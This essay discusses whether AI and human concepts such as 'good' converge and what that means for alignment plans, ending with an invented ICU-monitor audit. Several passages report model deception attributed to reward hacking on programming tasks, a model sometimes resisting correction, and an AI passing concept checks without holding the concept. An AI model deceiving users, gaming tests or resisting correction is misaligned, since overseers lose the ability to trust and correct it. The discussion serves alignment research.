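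Researchers will find it hard to learn where people and AIs stop sharing abstractions. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they have to study stand-ins such as honesty, because they can't safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. To supervise an AI, people also have to give instructions that it interprets correctly and understand its reasons well enough to object. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post observed that a president who makes every decision from an AI's briefings has already handed over much of the decision-making.

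Kokotajlo expects companies to trust AIs too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that AIs might later hand decisions back, so people should keep their own institutions working in the meantime.

### What each plan requires

The four plans need different things from the conditions for convergence:

| Plan | Data | Tasks | Resolution | Senses |
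|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment by default | A wide record of what people do and want | Varied prediction, then ratings that favour the right concept | The system must model things at human scale | Descriptions can replace a missing sense, except for what people seldom mention |
| Retargeting | Enough examples to identify the concept inside the AI | Training must keep the concept in use | The concept must survive a move to finer descriptions | Each extra sense adds outcomes that the goal leaves open |
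| Eliciting knowledge | Some cases that people fully understand | Good prediction must depend on the fact in question | At least as fine as the human concept needs | Everything the human concept depends on, with extras harmless |
| Handing over decisions | Concepts must hold in situations outside everyone's data | No reward for a convenient misreading of instructions | Every scale at which the decisions have effects | People must be able to check reasons that rest on the AI's own sensors |

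Eliciting knowledge depends least on convergence, because it tolerates an AI that senses more than people do or measures more finely. Handing over decisions depends on it most, and Redwood Research's version falls between the two, because "let these people correct you" is a narrower concept than "good", though an AI could misread it too.

### How far current systems meet the conditions

Language models start in a favourable position for alignment. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* describes training on human text as distilling human intelligence into the model, which then uses human language and concepts and deeply understands human values. The experiments on pictures, colours and translated sentences mostly support this for broad, familiar categories. They give much less support for fine distinctions, such as which fruits are typical, and hardly any for situations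 nobody has written about.

Reinforcement learning trains models on narrower tasks than predicting varied text. In the *Dialogue* on whether good is a natural abstraction, the AI safety researcher known as davidad argues that leading models have grasped what good is, and Gabriel Alfour argues that nobody has. They agree that the models often deceive their users, which is telling because davidad has the higher opinion of the models. He attributes the deception to reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which he thinks rewarded a "cheating personality" and linked programming with amorality inside the models. Both men are reporting their own experience, and neither measured the models' concepts before and after this training.

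Davidad also cites experiments in which models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour began misbehaving in unrelated settings. He takes this as a sign that good behaviour could spread just as widely. If so, a model's moral concepts are broad enough for training to move them as a unit. That is encouraging, but it also means that a careless reward for passing tests could affect the model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to programming. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood Research's plan, has a similar concern. According to *Monday AI Radar 22*, he sees a pattern of everyday misalignment in current models that could become catastrophic if developers don't fix it.

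The condition that learners share data is harder to meet when models train on machine-generated data. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, notes that researchers are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and models that judge other models. Most of the papers never define values and instead use people's preferences between two answers, so part of the concept may be lost before any machine copies it.

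A simple calculation shows what repeated copying could do. Suppose that each generation of models learns yes-or-no moral judgements from the previous one and copies 98% of them correctly, with random errors. After n generations, the agreement with people is

½ (1 + 0.96ⁿ),

which is 98% after one generation and 83% after ten. Real errors might cancel out if each model learned from many others, or they might all lean the same way, which would be worse.

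Giving a system sensors that people lack affects the remaining two conditions, resolution and senses. The system learns concepts that human text has no words for, which will cause trouble for any plan in which people check the system's reasons.

### Moral concepts

If a model's concept of good differs slightly from ours, we may have only our own judgement to check it against, because no instrument measures goodness the way a thermometer measures temperature.

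Some writers think human data are enough anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026), Harry Law accepts this as a matter of logic but calls it misleading about the systems developers build, because those systems absorb human norms from human text. A 2025 post, *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, draws a similar conclusion from experience with language models. Its author finds the models "really nice and somewhat naive".

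That post's author considers Claude Opus 3 so well aligned that it resists attempts to make it harmful. But a model that resists bad changes because it is confident in its idea of good may also resist a change that would correct that idea, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep AIs correctable. The author admits that the model has sometimes resisted correction, but expects it to accept changes towards good ends and asks Anthropic to check. Under alignment by default, a firm concept of good would count as success, whereas Redwood Research's plan needs the AI to defer even when doing so conflicts with its own concept of good.

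Others trace moral concepts to the particular history of our species. If Anyone Builds It's *Human Values Are Contingent* describes friendship as a distant result of the need for allies in a tribe. People can predict what others will find funny by asking what they find funny themselves, but an AI that lacks a human brain has to work it out without relying on its own reactions. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* thought that intelligent primates converge on the concept "good" if they cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members. Human cultures would then share it, but intelligent creatures descended from social insects might not.

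This origin doesn't by itself prevent a language model from learning the concept. Money is also a product of human history, and models understand it well. Another commenter, who defends natural abstractions in general, guessed that "good" isn't one, but thought it might be for a learner whose observations are of people, which is true of language models.

The difficulty starts with cases that people have not yet judged. People have praised and blamed each other in writing for thousands of years, so a model has plenty of data on lying to a friend, but it has almost none on how to treat a million copies of one mind. Two learners could answer a question about a gas by running the same experiment, but there is no such test for how to treat the copies, so each learner extends its concept in whatever way its training makes easiest. A person facing that question can at least consult human reactions.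 However, some users find that current models already extend human moral judgement to new cases surprisingly well.

Kulveit worries that models and humans may share the concept "good" only within a narrow range of training. According to his *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, more reinforcement learning would then be dangerous, because it could move the models' concept further from the human one. A good model would also be less likely to remain good after many rounds of improving itself. He also considers the possibility that the models' concept is natural, in which case people could do harm by refusing to hand over decisions or by retraining the models towards narrower human goals.

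Davidad and Alfour tried to work out what evidence would settle their disagreement. In the *Dialogue*, Alfour says that if morality were like computing integrals, whole classes of moral problems would have agreed solutions. Davidad replies that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. Alfour would accept progress on old dilemmas such as abortion or euthanasia as evidence, provided the solutions became common knowledge. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion will have dissolved by 2032. The test is fair, but it is slow for anyone who must decide sooner whether to rely on a model.

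Alfour also thinks it is easier for a model to learn people's understanding of good than to learn what is good. Most of the plans require only people's understanding, including those for a reporter that answers questions in human terms and for a corrigible assistant. The exception is an AI that decides for people in situations they have never considered. It would need to learn more than people's understanding, and it is unclear whether there is more to learn.

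A system can also have a moral concept without acting on it. Another commenter on Kulveit's post pointed out that people have the concepts of complete selfishness and complete selflessness, although hardly anyone lives by either. Davidad compares the models to a student who has grasped calculus but still makes mistakes in the exam. Worse, a system might use the concept against people, since knowing exactly what they count as honest is useful for deceiving them. No agreement score can rule this out, because it measures how a system classifies things rather than how it acts.

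A further comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests testing the sorting by training one learner on another's yes-or-no answers, then checking whether it gives the same answers to new questions. Each new question should eliminate about half of the rules that fit the training answers, so one of those rules picked at random would pass 20 questions about once in a million tries. To learn anything about the range of a moral concept, researchers would have to train on familiar cases, such as broken promises, and test on strange ones. They would also need several people to answer the strange questions independently, because where people disagree there is no single human judgement for a model to match.

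### What developers can do in training

In his conversation with Wentworth about the gas, Soto observed that developers can deliberately train an AI on tasks at the scale people care about. Park's experiment with cities suggests that these tasks should be varied. An AI trained this way may learn less from data at other scales, though learning from that data may be the reason for building it. A related idea is to require a network to be consistent across several resolutions, but the classifier that does this still makes errors that no person would.

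Soto also asked what would happen to the retargeting plan if an AI developed a strange goal and reshaped its concepts before anyone inspected them. The natural remedy is to check the concepts throughout training, with the number of checks depending on how quickly concepts can change. Checking 100 concepts every 1,000 steps over a million training steps would require 100,000 checks, or about 1,700 hours at a minute each. If a concept could change within ten steps, checking every ten steps would take about 170,000 hours. Soto said that needing a trillion checks would make the plan unworkable, but doubted that it would take that many.

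Automatic checks would take less work, but developers would have to avoid training the AI to pass them, because it might learn to do so without having the concept. They would also need tools that reliably find the concept. In chess and protein models, researchers have found only some of the human concepts they looked for.

Keeping some human data in each generation limits the drift from copying. If, in the calculation above, a fifth of each generation's judgements come from people and the rest from the previous model, agreement with people is 92% after ten generations instead of 83%. It never falls below 91%, whereas with no human data it eventually falls to chance (50%).

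Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. Training on these judgements can also push a system towards predicting what raters believe, as in the vault. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* argues that models trained on human text may pick up its writers' evolved drives along with their concepts. Developers might filter out some of these drives if they knew what to keep. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes that evolutionary psychology could help by explaining what people value and when they are likely to be wrong about it, for example in surroundings very unlike those they evolved in.

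### Auditing a hospital monitor

Consider an AI that monitors patients in intensive care. It learned from the notes of doctors and nurses and from raw waveforms, which record blood pressure and breathing 250 times a second. Staff see only averages on a screen. Developers trained the AI to predict the next note and to predict emergencies in the next six hours. It has a feature that tracks what nurses call distress. Another feature, W, rises before some emergencies and matches nothing in the notes. An auditor might fill in the following table, in which the details and results are invented:

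| | "Patient in distress" | W |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partly shared, since nurses wrote the notes after seeing the patients | Not shared, since staff have never studied raw waveforms |
| Tasks | Partly shared, since the AI learned to predict notes and emergencies but not to relieve distress | Shared, since staff also want to foresee emergencies |
| Resolution | Shared, since distress lasts for minutes or hours | Not shared, since W depends on changes within one heartbeat |
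| Senses | Partly shared, since nurses see and hear the patient while the AI reads about it | Not shared, although a screen could display the waveform |
| Translation | From the AI to staff, in words they already use | From the AI to staff, who must first learn the concept |
| Hardest test | Patients who can't show distress | Measuring W without the AI, in a second hospital |
| Result | Passes for patients who can respond, fails for the others | Predicts emergencies in both hospitals, but nobody knows why |
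| Permitted use | An alarm for patients who can respond | A reason to examine the patient, but not to treat |

An AI can misreport even distress, though it has read thousands of descriptions of it. Some patients in intensive care receive drugs that stop them from moving, so they can't grimace or complain, and a nurse may write "comfortable" about someone in pain. An AI that has learned to predict these notes will then report comfort too, like the human simulator in the vault. The waveforms may well contain signs of pain, and a direct translator would report them.

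To tell these apart, the auditor needs patients who could later describe what they had felt. Suppose the AI agrees with the patients' own accounts in 912 of 960 ordinary cases, but in only 12 of 40 cases where the patient couldn't move. Its overall agreement is 92%, even though it usually fails in the cases where staff most need help. The auditor can also look for pairs of patients who had nearly identical waveforms but only one of whom could complain. If the AI reports distress only for the patient who could complain, it is probably predicting the notes.

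The auditor would apply the procedure for unfamiliar concepts to W. If W passes every other test but no one can explain it, the hospital can still use it to send a doctor to the bedside, because the doctor will examine the patient and can catch a false alarm. The hospital shouldn't start a treatment based on W alone, because staff couldn't tell when the AI was wrong.

The audit also shows which of the four plans would be safe here. Asking the AI about distress is reasonable for patients who can respond. Retargeting it to minimise distress would be dangerous, because its concept of distress partly follows the notes, and the notes describe heavily sedated patients as "comfortable". Relying on nurses' ratings of its alarms has a similar flaw, since tired nurses may reward it for staying quiet. Kokotajlo gives the example of a smaller handover in a hospital, where managers let an AI decide much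 of a patient's care because it has proved more competent than the staff. The evidence in the table would not justify such a handover for patients who can't move, however well the AI did with everyone else.

If the hospital later trains the AI to raise fewer false alarms, the auditor should repeat the tests, starting with the patients who can't move. These patients can't complain aloud, so an alarm about them is the easiest to mistake for a false one.
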